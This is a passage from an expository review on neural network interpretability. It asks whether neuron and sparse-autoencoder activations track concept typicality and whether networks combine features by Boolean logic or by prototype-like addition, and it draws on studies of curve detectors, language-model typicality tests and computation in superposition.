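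Another of their neurons activates most strongly for snow and skiing, and more weakly for dogs. Dogs aren't examples of snow, even poor ones, so the weaker activations don't reflect lower typicality here. The neuron may just have two unrelated roles, or the network may have learned to connect snow and dogs from pictures of sled dogs. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* proposes that intermediate activations can carry statistical associations of this kind, and uses a synthetic dataset to show how they could help researchers find misleading cues that a network has learned.

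Weak activation resembles typicality most clearly for a much simpler concept. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) studied neurons in the image network InceptionV1 that respond to curves at a particular angle. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into good curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and images with no curve, without seeing how strongly each image activated one of these neurons. The first two groups separated cleanly by activation, and the imperfect curves, which were too flat, slightly rotated or broken by an angle, mostly produced weaker responses.

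Rare strong responses could make a neuron look more consistent than it is, so Cammarata and colleagues also weighted each response by its strength and frequency. Good and imperfect curves together accounted for 55% of the neuron's average activation. Some of the rest came from images with faint curves that Cammarata had missed.

They also tested the neuron with drawings of two straight lines meeting at an angle. It responded when either line matched part of its preferred curve, and most strongly when both did. This shows that a trained neuron can respond to partial matches, roughly as the adding neuron does with a low threshold. The trained neuron's output is also a weighted sum of activations in the previous layer, with negative sums set to zero.

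Even so, the curve neuron is only partly comparable to a human concept. Its response depends mainly on angle and curvature, whereas a prototype of a bird summarises many attributes, including some that don't show in a picture. Images without curves also tend to produce values near zero before the cut, while curves facing the wrong way produce strongly negative ones, so some curves score lower than a straight line. That order makes sense for detecting an angle, but it doesn't reflect how good an example of a curve each image is.

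A direct test would compare a neuron's activations with people's typicality ratings for pictures of many birds, all with the same size, position and background. It would also need pictures of other things, to check that the neuron responds less to a bat than to a penguin. *Beyond Top Activations* estimates that checking one explanation of one neuron across its whole activation range costs about $600 if people label 50,000 images, and that labeling errors can significantly distort the results for rare concepts. A typicality test could be much smaller because most of its pictures would come from one category.

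### Weighted sums instead of formulas

Oikarinen and Weng's linear explanations, the weighted sums of concepts described earlier, don't divide activations into ranges. The probability that each concept is present in an image comes either from human labels or from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. A search selects up to ten concepts, adding each only if it noticeably improves predictions on images not used to fit the weights.

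They tested the finished explanations on another set of images, using a different version of SigLIP to estimate the concepts. In the last layers of ResNet-18, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.44 with the actual activations, compared with 0.20 for Network Dissection's single labels. When a model from another family estimated the concepts, the correlations were 0.32 and 0.16, so the advantage didn't depend only on using two related models.

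A harder test replaced a neuron's activations with those predicted by an explanation and measured how much the network's performance changed. A perfect explanation would score 1, and always predicting the neuron's average would score 0. In ResNet-50, the weighted sums scored 0.07 and Network Dissection scored 0.02. The sums did better, but they still missed nearly everything that mattered to the network's predictions.

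Oikarinen and Weng prefer sums to logical formulas because sums can predict graded activations and are much faster to fit. They also object that the five-range method gives each neuron 15 concepts that interact in complicated ways, whereas their sums for ResNet-50 use fewer than five on average. These are reasonable arguments that sums are more convenient, but they don't replace the missing test of sums against Boolean formulas.

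In ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, the SigLIP explanations averaged only 1.8 concepts, yet their correlation with the activations was 0.35, about twice that of the single labels from CLIP-Dissect. With so few concepts to add, much of the gain probably came from choosing concepts that fit a wider range of activations rather than from adding concepts together.

Even a sum of several concepts may involve little combination. If snowmobiles, skis and sleds never appeared in the same picture, the weights would only give each one its own level of activation. "Snowmobile OR ski OR sled" would describe the same images, without the levels. Only images in which the concepts occur together can distinguish the two accounts.

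We could compare them by adding a term for the product of two concepts' scores, giving *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* + *w*₃*ab*. A neuron that requires both concepts should need the product term, while one that adds them should not. But this test also needs borderline cases, because when the scores are only 0 or 1, the activation of the red-square neuron is exactly 0.5*ab*, even though the neuron works by adding.

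Another problem is that the probabilities can reflect image clarity as well as typicality. A score of 0.6 for "dog" might come from a clear picture of an unusual dog or a blurred picture of an ordinary one. A weighted sum treats the two cases alike, so a good fit wouldn't show that the neuron responds to how typical the dog is.

### Weak activations in language models

There is also evidence from language models against the idea that stronger activation means a better example. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, measured how neurons responded to texts from different categories, such as news about business, sport, or science and technology. For each category, a neuron's activations formed roughly a bell curve. In the neurons that responded most strongly, the curves for different categories had different centres and often overlapped little.

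They then looked at example texts from the middle and both ends of these curves. For one neuron, texts near the middle of the science and technology curve were about subjects such as computer chips. Those at the upper end mixed technology with business, including an article about subscription prices for Wi-Fi. If activation measured typicality, the clearest technology articles should have been at the upper end. Closeness to the middle of the curve would be a better measure of typicality here, but Haider and colleagues show only a few examples from two neurons.

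Haider and colleagues have stronger evidence that the ranges affect how the models work. To remove a concept, they altered a neuron's activations only within that concept's range instead of switching the neuron off. This reduced unintended damage to other concepts by up to 25 percentage points. But they also found that the ranges overlapped substantially in early layers, and *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) describes categories that overlap across a neuron's levels of activation, with less mixing at higher levels.

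Latents in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) show a similar pattern. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. Nearly all of one latent's strongest activations were on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It also activated, more weakly, on similar bridges, other monuments and related tourist attractions.

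Another suspension bridge shares many attributes with the Golden Gate Bridge, so a weaker response to it could reflect similarity to a stored description. But it isn't an atypical Golden Gate Bridge, because only one such bridge exists. A nearby tourist attraction may not look like the bridge, and may activate the latent only because people mention the two together. Atypical examples can also activate a latent strongly. Templeton and colleagues list wormholes, along with trains and tunnels, among the things that strongly activate a latent for transit infrastructure.

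Many of a latent's weakest activations may have nothing to do with its label. Templeton and colleagues had a language model rate how well texts matched each latent's proposed meaning. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that, by these ratings, the median text that activates the Golden Gate Bridge latent is unrelated to the bridge. The post compares naming a latent after its strongest examples to calling water "the drowning liquid". One commenter replies that removing small activations harms the model's predictions less than removing large ones, but still has some effect.

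Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) propose a definition of linear representation in which moving further along a direction makes the same feature more intense, and changing the meaning requires changing direction. Under this definition, a penguin would differ from a robin mainly in direction, and a stronger activation might only mean that birds were more prominent in the text. The updates also report some evidence that several latents together represent a broad topic. If so, a general bird latent might respond weakly to penguins because a more specific latent responds to them instead.

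This makes it risky to look for typicality in a single latent. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) compared the whole set of latents active for a category word with the sets active for its members, and found that the overlap barely correlated with human typicality ratings. But they recorded only which latents were active, not how strongly, so activation strength could still carry information about typicality.

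## Do networks grade examples and combinations as people do?

Typicality may show in a network's activations as a whole even if no single neuron or latent tracks it. Researchers can check whether the activations for "bird" are closer to those for "robin" than to those for "penguin". They can also ask a language model to judge how typical each bird is. Both methods resemble the psychologists' experiments more than measuring single neurons does, but they reveal less about how individual features combine.

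### How a simple network could learn typicality

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, show how typicality could arise from the way properties occur together in the world. They analysed a network simple enough to solve exactly. It takes an item, such as a canary, as input and predicts the item's properties, such as whether it can fly. It has one hidden layer, and each neuron outputs a weighted sum of its inputs without changing negative values to zero.

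During training, the hidden layer comes to represent a few distinctions, such as animals versus plants or birds versus fish. For each distinction, every item has a position *v* and every property has a weight *u*. Saxe and colleagues define *v* as the item's typicality and the list of weights as the prototype:

*v* of an item = (sum of *u* over the properties it has) ÷ *Ps*

*u* of a property = (sum of *v* over the items that have it) ÷ *Ps*

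Here *P* is the number of items and *s* is the strength of the distinction in the training data. The prototype is a weighted average of the items' properties, in which typical items count most. The training data determine both sets of values, and the network learns them together, so the definitions are not as circular as they look.

A small example with three animals shows how this works. The values below satisfy both equations, apart from a constant that rescales them.

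| Property | Robin | Penguin | Salmon | Weight in prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feathers | Yes | Yes | No | 1 |
| Beak | Yes | Yes | No | 1 |
| Flies | Yes | No | No | 1 |
| Swims | No | Yes | Yes | −2 |
| Scales | No | No | Yes | −2 |
| Gills | No | No | Yes | −2 |
| **Typicality** | **1** | **0** | **−2** | |

The weights of each animal's properties add up to 3 for the robin, 0 for the penguin and −6 for the salmon, in proportion to their typicality values. The penguin scores 0 because swimming cancels out its feathers and beak. But a rose would also score 0, since it has none of these properties. This kind of typicality is a position between birds and fish, so it can't separate an atypical bird from something that isn't an animal. The network would need its other distinctions for that.

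The theory also suggests which combined concepts a network would represent separately. Saxe and colleagues contrast dogs, which share many properties, with things that are red and cannot swim. In a simplified case with 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and a moderate amount of noise, the network learns a category only if its number of members multiplied by its number of shared properties exceeds about 1,265. Forty items that share 40 properties are enough, but a category whose members shared only the two properties that define it would need more than 630 members. This network would therefore probably not learn a distinction for "red AND NOT able to swim", even though it is a valid Boolean combination.

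The network can't handle many combinations because it only adds the effects of its inputs. Suppose it has separate inputs for "peeled", "apple" and "tomato", and predicts that apples and tomatoes are equally red. Adding "peeled" then changes the predicted redness of both by the same amount, although a peeled tomato is still red and a peeled apple is not. Saxe and colleagues acknowledge that their model can "barely scratch the surface" of how people use meaning, and that effects of context require nonlinear processing. Their proof shows that a network can learn typicality and prototypes without having them built in, but only tests of trained models can show whether large networks do so.

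### Finding the categories but not the typical members

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 40 language models against human ratings from three classic studies (Rosch, 1973; Rosch, 1975; McCloskey and Glucksberg, 1978). Together, the studies cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. People rated an orange as a typical fruit, for example, and a squash as a much less typical one.

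Shani and colleagues tested three kinds of models. The oldest, Word2Vec and GloVe, give each word one fixed list of numbers. Encoders such as BERT produce representations of a text, and decoders such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen predict the next word. The largest model had 72 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The researchers could not include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because they needed access to internal representations.

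They first tested whether the models separate the categories. They put each item into a neutral sentence such as "This is a robin", recorded the activations in every layer, and used a standard algorithm to sort the items into as many clusters as there were human categories. They scored the match by adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. The models' best layers averaged about 0.55. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models 100 times larger.

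In the second test, on typicality, Shani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each item and the name of its category. Cosine similarity is higher the more closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The table gives the rank correlation between these similarities and the human ratings, using the representations in each model's input layer.

| Model | Rosch 1973 | Rosch 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 |
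|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| CLIP text encoder | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 (70 billion) | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 (32 billion) | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

A correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in rank. The layers that separated the categories best usually matched human typicality rankings even less well. For Llama 3, the three correlations fell to −0.11, 0.02 and 0.05. A layer can therefore distinguish birds from furniture without ranking the birds as people do.

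Disagreement among people might limit how well any model can match their typicality ratings. Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, cite evidence that people agree little about typicality, whereas Saxe and colleagues cite studies in which the ratings were highly reproducible. Both can be right, because an average over many people can be stable even when individuals differ. But Word2Vec reached 0.35 to 0.44 on the same ratings, so unreliable ratings can't be the main reason the large decoders scored low.

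The measure may be a better explanation. Cosine similarity compares whole representations, including parts that have nothing to do with being a good example of a bird, such as how formal a word is. It is also somewhat unclear what Shani and colleagues compared. They mention the category's name when describing their method, but the centre of the category's cluster in the captions of their results.

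The difference matters if typical members lie at an extreme, as they do in the theory of Saxe and colleagues. Suppose three birds have typicality values of 1, 2 and 3. The centre is 2, so the most and least typical birds are equally far from it. Measuring closeness to the centre would then miss the typicality the network had learned.

Shani and colleagues conclude more broadly that language models compress concepts efficiently, while people keep more nuance. They score a set of categories by adding the information in an item's category, in bits, to the spread of the members within each category. Lower scores are better. The models' clusters always scored better than the human categories. But the clustering algorithm minimises that same spread in the same activations, which gives its clusters a large advantage. Their better scores are therefore weak evidence that people and models organise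 concepts for different purposes.

### Richer tests of the same kind of model

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a much closer match with people in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. They gave Llama 3 descriptions instead of single words. After seeing examples of descriptions paired with words, the model had to predict the word for a new description, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". With 24 examples, it produced the right word 89% of the time. The researchers used the activations behind these predictions as the model's representations of the concepts.

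Xu and colleagues assigned each item to the category with the most similar prototype. This matched the human category for 91% of items, compared with 78% for an older set of word vectors. Comparing items with individual members of each category worked about as well, so the result doesn't show that the model stores prototypes. They also predicted human ratings on 52 scales, such as the speed of animals, with a median correlation of 0.82.

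The match was weaker when people had to pick the odd one out of three pictured objects. The representations predicted 52% of these choices. Guessing would predict 33%, and the most any model could predict was about 68%, because people disagree with each other. The predictions were worst when people had relied on colour or texture, which may be hard to learn from text.

These results conflict less with those of Shani and colleagues than they seem to. Both studies found that the models separate human categories. A model can group a penguin with the birds as long as its activations for the penguin are closer to those for birds than to those for other categories, however it ranks birds by typicality. The 52 scales also measure something other than typicality, since knowing how fast a cheetah is doesn't tell us how good an example of an animal it is.

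But someone judging typicality would need to know such attributes and how much to weight each. The representations may contain this information even if cosine similarity doesn't reveal it. Researchers could test this by learning the weights from typicality ratings in some categories and using them to predict the ratings in others. Using the descriptions from Xu and colleagues would also show how much the bare words limited the models.

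Some evidence suggests that particular directions in a language model carry graded human judgments. In *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025), the positions of sentences along a few directions in Gemma 2 helped predict what share of people would call an event possible, and did so better than the probabilities the model gave to the sentences. Possibility is different from typicality, but the result shows that a model's activations can reflect a graded human judgment better than its output probabilities do.

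### Corners and mixtures

If a network represents a category with more than one direction, the shape of that representation might explain how the network grades the category's members. Kiho Park and colleagues have proposed that language models represent a set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, as a polytope (a flat-sided shape, like a pyramid) with a corner for each alternative.

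*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes a related proposal about DINOv2, an image network trained on unlabelled pictures. DINOv2 divides a picture into patches and represents each patch by a list of activations. Fel and colleagues suggest that this list is a sum of several mixtures, each made from a few extreme examples, or archetypes. For instance, one mixture might place a patch close to "rabbit" among the animals, another close to "brown" among the colours, and a third close to "fluffy" among the textures.

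The weights in each mixture are positive or zero and add up to 1. A patch could be 0.8 rabbit and 0.2 cat, but it could never go beyond pure rabbit, whereas along a single linear direction it could become more rabbit-like without limit. The network's design makes such mixtures plausible because each attention head, which moves information between patches, outputs a weighted average of this kind, and the network adds these outputs together. Its other components don't calculate averages, so the design doesn't guarantee that the activations are such mixtures.

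Fel and colleagues base their proposal partly on a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 latents. The latents' directions overlapped more than they would if spread as far apart as possible. The patches of a single image also formed a smooth, connected set, even after the researchers removed position information. These findings count against the simplest picture of sparse, nearly independent directions, but geometries without archetypes could produce them too.

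The proposal resembles prototype theory because it grades things by their closeness to a landmark. But its landmarks are archetypes, which are extreme examples, whereas a prototype summarises a whole category. Fel and colleagues connect their proposal to the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces, in which a concept is a region where anything between two members is also a member.

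Such regions are compatible with Boolean logic. If "brown" is one region and "rabbit" is another, the brown rabbits can be exactly the things in both, even though some are closer to the archetypes than others. The geometry could therefore explain graded examples without producing overextension, depending on how later layers read the activations. A unit that added closeness to "brown" and closeness to "rabbit" would let a strong match to one make up for a weak match to the other, while a unit that checked each region separately would not.

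### Peeled apples and counterfeit scarves

Behavioural tests show whether a model's answers about combinations resemble people's, regardless of how the model produces them. *Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests how properties change when concepts combine. A combination can keep a property of its parts. For example, an apple on a toothpick is still red. It can also cancel a property, since a rotten apple is no longer crisp, or have an emergent one that its parts are not known for, such as the instability of an apple on a toothpick.

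Song and colleagues collected unusual phrases from comparisons in ordinary text and had people label the phrases' properties, which gave 8,201 kept properties, 1,613 cancelled ones and 2,501 emergent ones. In one task, a model received a phrase and had to name an emergent property. In another, it received a noun and a property and had to invent a phrase in which the property was emergent. For "apple" and "rare", a good answer is "a blue apple".

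Models from 2024 did much worse on the second task. GPT-4o scored about 41 for naming emergent properties but about 20 for inventing phrases, on a measure that is higher when a property fits the whole phrase much better than either part. Even o1, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering, had difficulty inventing phrases. The models often chose a phrase in which one word already implied the property.

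Like the example of pet birds and their cages, these results concern the properties of a combined concept, not which things belong to it. Questions about membership are closer to the human experiments on overextension. Ross, Davidson and Kim (2025), in *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?*, studied questions such as "Is a counterfeit scarf still a scarf?" Their data cover 798 phrases, each rated by 12 people on a five-point scale. Of these phrases, 180 never occurred in a large collection of web text, so neither people nor models are likely to have memorised the answers for them.

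People often agreed about the new phrases, and their answers depended on both words. A homemade thing is usually still that kind of thing, but a homemade cat probably isn't a cat. A counterfeit watch is generally still a watch. The adjective's effect therefore varies with the noun, so intersecting the noun's set with a single fixed set of "counterfeit things" or "homemade things" would not be enough to produce these judgments.

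To see whether analogy could explain the answers, Ross and colleagues built a program that rated each new phrase from its ratings of similar familiar ones. For example, it might rate "counterfeit scarf" using its rating of "counterfeit watch". They measured how much the spread of ratings differed from people's, where 0 means no difference. On new phrases, the difference was 0.25 at best for the program and 0.17 for Llama 3. Random variation among the human raters would produce about 0.05.

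Ross and colleagues conclude that Llama 3 probably combines the meanings of the words in a phrase. Their results are reasonable evidence that it does more than their analogy program, especially since the two made mistakes on different phrases. But the program could use only 279 familiar phrases, whereas Llama 3 learned from an enormous amount of text and could have found better analogies. Even if Llama 3 does combine meanings, it could do so by changing attributes of the noun, as in the selective modification model, rather than by intersecting sets.

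The match with people was also incomplete. In *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* (2024), an earlier study of the same kind of question, most models were more likely than most people to answer yes to the title question.

### Do language models overextend?

No published study seems to test language models directly for overextension. The closest is *Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language* (2025), which asked ChatGPT to choose among phrases that pair animals with sounds. ChatGPT picked "The Horse Snorts" as a natural combination. The paper analysed such choices with a test from quantum physics, in line with the quantum models of human concepts. But choosing the most natural pair doesn't involve judging membership, so it can't reveal overextension.

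A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could ask a model about "sport", "game" and "sport which is a game" in separate conversations, so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. Models often give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, so they would also need a control like the one Chater and colleagues used, in which the single categories are judged twice. The items should be new, because a model's training data may include Hampton's experiments and the model could repeat the published results.

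Experiments would also need to control for wording. *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (2025) reports that reordering a set's elements can change models' answers about whether something belongs to the set, although order is irrelevant to both logic and similarity. A model could therefore violate Boolean logic for reasons unrelated to prototypes, so researchers would have to show that any overextension follows typicality or compensation.

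### Why the answers do not reveal the mechanism

Even clear overextension would not show how the features inside the model combine. Language models learn from text by people who overextend, so a model could learn to describe chess as a sport in some phrases without combining its features for sports and games. Logical answers would not show this either, because a model that writes out its reasoning can decide whether chess is a sport, then whether it is a game, and then apply AND to the two answers. The logic would be in the written steps, while each decision could still depend on similarity to a prototype.

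Similar ratings can also come from representations with a different structure. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) compared how people and models rated sentences, including sarcasm and slang. Models matched people fairly well on the ratings, but much less well on the pattern of similarities among the sentences. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) found that people's concepts have much the same structure whether researchers ask for lists of features or judgments of similarity. The models of the time were not consistent across tasks in this way, so a single task could give a misleading picture of their concepts.

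Recording activations doesn't fully solve the problem because, as Xu and colleagues point out, language models generating ordinary text do not necessarily use the representations identified in their study. A direction might rank birds exactly as people do, yet removing it might not change any of the model's answers about birds. To show that the model uses such a direction, a researcher would have to change the activations along it and check whether the answers change as predicted. To study combination, the researcher would have to change the features for two concepts separately and then together, and compare the joint effect with the separate ones.

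## Does superposition break logical description?

Changing one feature to measure its effect only works if the other features stay as they were. Superposition makes this hard to guarantee because the features' directions overlap. This difficulty does not necessarily mean that logical formulas are the wrong way to describe a network.

That conclusion mixes two claims. The first, that most single neurons have no short formula, is probably true, since researchers have judged many of them to be polysemantic. The second, much stronger claim is that networks have no Boolean structure at any level, so that even someone who knew all the features could not use AND, OR and NOT to state how they combine. This doesn't follow from the first claim, because a layer can follow an exact rule that none of its neurons follows alone.

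### Codes for coloured shapes

*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) explains how this can happen with examples from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. Suppose a network must represent 16 coloured shapes, made from four colours and four shapes, and each neuron is either on or off.

| Code | Neurons | Formula for one neuron | Two coloured shapes at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | "red AND square" | No confusion |
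| Compositional | 8 | "red" | Unclear which colour goes with which shape |
| Dense | 4 | A list of eight coloured shapes | May look like a different coloured shape |

The local code has a neuron for every coloured shape. It uses many neurons, but a later neuron can pick out any set of coloured shapes by adding up the neurons for that set. For example, the later neuron could respond to black circles and white triangles but not to black triangles or white circles. A linear probe, a weighted sum fitted to predict a concept, could also find "red" by adding up the four neurons for red shapes. Olah doubts that this code has a feature for red, so a successful probe is weak evidence that a network has the feature.

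The compositional code has a neuron for each colour and each shape, so a red square turns on two neurons. This is the easiest code to describe logically, but a weighted sum can no longer pick out only black circles and white triangles. Their two scores add up to the same total as the scores for a black triangle and a white circle, because both pairs use the same four weights. The first pair therefore can't both score above a cut-off while the second pair both score below it.

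In the dense code, each of the 16 on-off patterns of four neurons stands for one coloured shape. If the patterns are assigned arbitrarily, each neuron is on for eight coloured shapes that have nothing in common, so no short formula describes when it is on. The four neurons together still give an exact rule for each coloured shape. For example, the rule for a red square might be "neuron 1 on AND neurons 2, 3 and 4 off". A later neuron can detect that pattern, but usually no weighted sum of the four neurons can detect everything red. The code also fails when two coloured shapes appear together. If a blue circle turns on only neuron 3, showing it next to a red square turns on neurons 1 and 3, which may be the pattern for a green triangle.

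Olah uses a counting argument to show that composition and superposition compete for the same activation patterns. A layer of *m* on-off neurons has 2ᵐ patterns. If *n* features can occur in any combination, they need 2ⁿ patterns, so the layer can represent at most *m* features. If no two features occur together, each needs only one pattern, and the layer can represent 2ᵐ features. Ten neurons can therefore represent ten features that combine freely or 1,024 features that never combine.

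Most features are somewhere in between, because they sometimes combine but are usually absent. Suppose there are 100 features and at most two are ever present together. This gives 5,051 possibilities: no features, any one of the 100, or any of 4,950 pairs. Thirteen neurons are enough to represent them, since they have 8,192 on-off patterns. If the 100 features combined freely, they would need 100 neurons. The combinations that never occur leave what Olah calls "holes", which the network can use to store more features.

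One of Thorpe's codes is also such a mixture. The colours share a few neurons and the shapes share others, so green might turn on neurons A and B while a square turns on D and E. Each neuron is polysemantic, but "green AND square" still has a simple meaning as a combination of directions. The counting argument shows only that there are enough patterns, not that a later neuron could read the features from them.

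### When overlapping directions imitate human errors

Real activations vary in strength, so researchers usually read a feature by measuring how far the activations extend along its direction. The table shows these readings for three features whose directions lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, with each present feature at strength 1.

| Features present | Reading for 1 | Reading for 2 | Reading for 3 |
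|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A cut-off of 0.6 finds any feature that is present alone, but misses both when two are present. If each feature independently occurs in 1% of inputs, two or more occur together in only about 0.03%. The cut-off would therefore work on about 99.97% of inputs but fail on all the inputs needed to test AND.

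The layer still contains the information about pairs, however. A cut-off of 0.4 gives correct answers whenever at most two features are present. A later neuron could compute "1 AND 2" by adding the two readings, since the total is 1 when both features are present and at most 0.5 when only one is. But if all three features are present, their directions cancel out and the activations are the same as when no features are present, so no method of reading the layer can distinguish the two cases.

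Now suppose the three directions are at 0, 45 and 90 degrees. When only the two outer features are present, the middle one reads 1.41, which is higher than its reading of 1 when it is the only feature present. If the outer features were "pet" and "bird" and the middle one were "cage", this would look like the emergent attribute that people give to pet birds. But the false reading would be the same if the middle feature were "tax law".

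Choosing another cut-off doesn't help. When only the two outer features are present, the activations lie on a straight line between those for the middle feature alone and those for all three. Any cut-off on a weighted sum that detects the middle feature in both of those cases will therefore wrongly detect it when only the outer two are present. A more complicated rule could tell these cases apart if every strength were exactly 0 or 1. If strengths can vary, no rule can always do so, because a middle feature at strength 1.41 gives the same activations as the two outer features at strength 1.

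Overlap can also look like compensation. In the earlier example of five features in a plane, each feature adds 0.31 to its neighbour's reading when fully present. Something that scores 0.6 for squareness would fall below a cut-off of 0.7 by itself, but a fully present neighbouring feature for redness would raise the squareness reading to 0.91. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) call this positive interference in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. They call it negative interference when one feature lowers another's reading, as in the 120-degree example. In a table of judgments, positive interference would look like overextension and negative interference like underextension.

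Researchers could distinguish interference from compensation by adding features unrelated to either concept, because any feature with an overlapping direction can cause interference. They could also retrain the network from a different random start. A learned connection between pet birds and cages should reappear, while accidental overlaps should change. Neither test would be decisive if training places related features close together, because interference would then also depend on meaning.

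Some interference comes from the researcher's choice of direction. Garg and colleagues distinguish the vector that a feature adds to the activations from the probe vector that reads it. If "cat" and "happy" have directions 60 degrees apart, reading "cat" along its own direction gives 1.5 when both are present. Reading it along a direction at right angles to "happy" removes the interference, and rescaling brings the reading back to 1. With more features than dimensions, linear probes can't remove all the interference, but they can keep it small if each probe vector is nearly at right angles to the vectors that the other features add.

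Garg and colleagues calculated how many neurons are needed for linear probes to work on every combination of up to *k* features. The number grows nearly with the square of *k*, but only with the logarithm of the total number of features. Doubling *k* therefore requires almost four times as many neurons, while storing many more features requires relatively few extra neurons. With a more complicated method of reading the features, the number grows roughly in proportion to *k*.

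Even a simple nonlinear step can help if combinations are rare. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives an example with two features in one dimension. As the features become rarer, setting negative readings to zero recovers almost all of their variation, while a purely linear method leaves at least half of it unexplained. Garg and colleagues found that such a step helps little in general, but they required correct answers for every combination, however rare.

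All these calculations assume that features have their own directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes the strong claim that all features do from the weak claim that some do, and lists counterexamples to the strong one. For example, language models represent the days of the week on a circle. If the seven days were evenly spaced, Wednesday would score 0.62 along the direction for Tuesday. This could be mistaken for a typicality score, even though Wednesday is not an example of Tuesday at all.

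### Computing many ANDs with few neurons

A network's later layers have to combine the features it stores. A single neuron can compute "A AND B" by adding the two features, subtracting 1 and setting negative results to zero. But 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs, which is far too many for each to have its own neuron.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves that a layer can compute all the pairs with far fewer neurons. In its design, each neuron reads a random selection of features and outputs the number present minus 1, or zero if none is present. The average output of the neurons that read both "red" and "square" shows whether both are present. If only these two features are present, each of these neurons outputs 1. If "red" is present without "square", each outputs zero unless it also reads another feature that is present. This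 is rare when few features are present, so the average stays close to zero.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of neurons needed grows as *m*^(2/3), where *m* is the number of features, even if the features are in superposition. Eight times as many features therefore need about four times as many neurons, although they form 64 times as many pairs. ANDs and weighted sums can express OR and NOT, so the method extends to other Boolean formulas. For formulas with many steps, Hänni and colleagues add layers that reduce the errors before they accumulate.

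Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that *n* neurons can compute at most about *n*²/log *n* features of this kind, though the number they can store may grow exponentially with *n*. Computation is more limited because the weights have to specify which features to combine, and *n* neurons have only about *n*² weights between them. Adler and Shavit also found a design that comes close to the limit. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes the design's capacity to a threshold after each stage, which removes errors instead of just reducing them.

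Trained networks may find different solutions. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained small networks to compute every pairwise AND of 100 inputs, with three inputs present at a time. In a typical network with 1,000 neurons, every neuron contributed to every answer. For any pair of inputs, such as "red" and "square", the neurons fell into four groups by whether each input raised or lowered their activation. The table shows approximate activations, ignoring interference from other inputs.

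| Present | P: both raise it | Q: only red raises it | R: only square raises it | S: both lower it | 4 × (P − Q − R + S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Red only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Square only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

None of the four groups computes "red AND square", but a weighted sum of them does. The same neurons fall into different groups for every other pair of inputs. Someone looking for formulas for individual neurons would therefore find a confusing mixture, even though the layer computes thousands of ANDs. This is the clearest counterexample to the idea that polysemantic neurons rule out logic, though it comes from a network that Newgas trained only to compute ANDs.

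The solution depended on sparsity. When ten or more of the 100 inputs were present together, the networks began to learn other solutions, especially if they had few neurons. In one of these, the answer for a pair was 0.4 if one input was present and 0.8 if both were. Training could therefore replace AND with addition, which lets a strong input compensate for a weak one when inputs are graded.

The choice of cut-off matters here as well. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, studied layers that store features along random directions and detect pairs by adding two readings. The total is about 2 if both features are present and about 1 if only one is, so 1.5 seems the natural cut-off. With 1,000 features, ten of them present, 45 pairs have both features present and 9,900 have just one. If interference is equally likely to push any of these pairs across the cut-off, it will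 cause 220 false detections for every missed pair. A researcher who counted errors instead of comparing error rates would conclude that the network strongly overextends.

The best cut-off is therefore above 1.5. For a million features with ten present at a time, Li and colleagues' formula gives about 2,200 dimensions with a cut-off of 1.5 and about 1,400 with the best cut-off. The formula is exact only in the limit of very large numbers, so these figures are rough, but both are far below a million. They include only the dimensions needed to store the features, and the network also needs a neuron to read each pair it detects. The figures also allow for errors on rare combinations, unlike the results of Garg and colleagues.

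Even when a concept can be read accurately from a network, the network may not be able to combine it with others. Hänni and colleagues proved that even when a cut-off perfectly separates positive from negative examples for each of two features, there may be no cut-off after one more layer that does the same for their AND. This can happen when the gap between positive and negative examples is extremely small. Their constructions need every reading to be close to 0 or 1.

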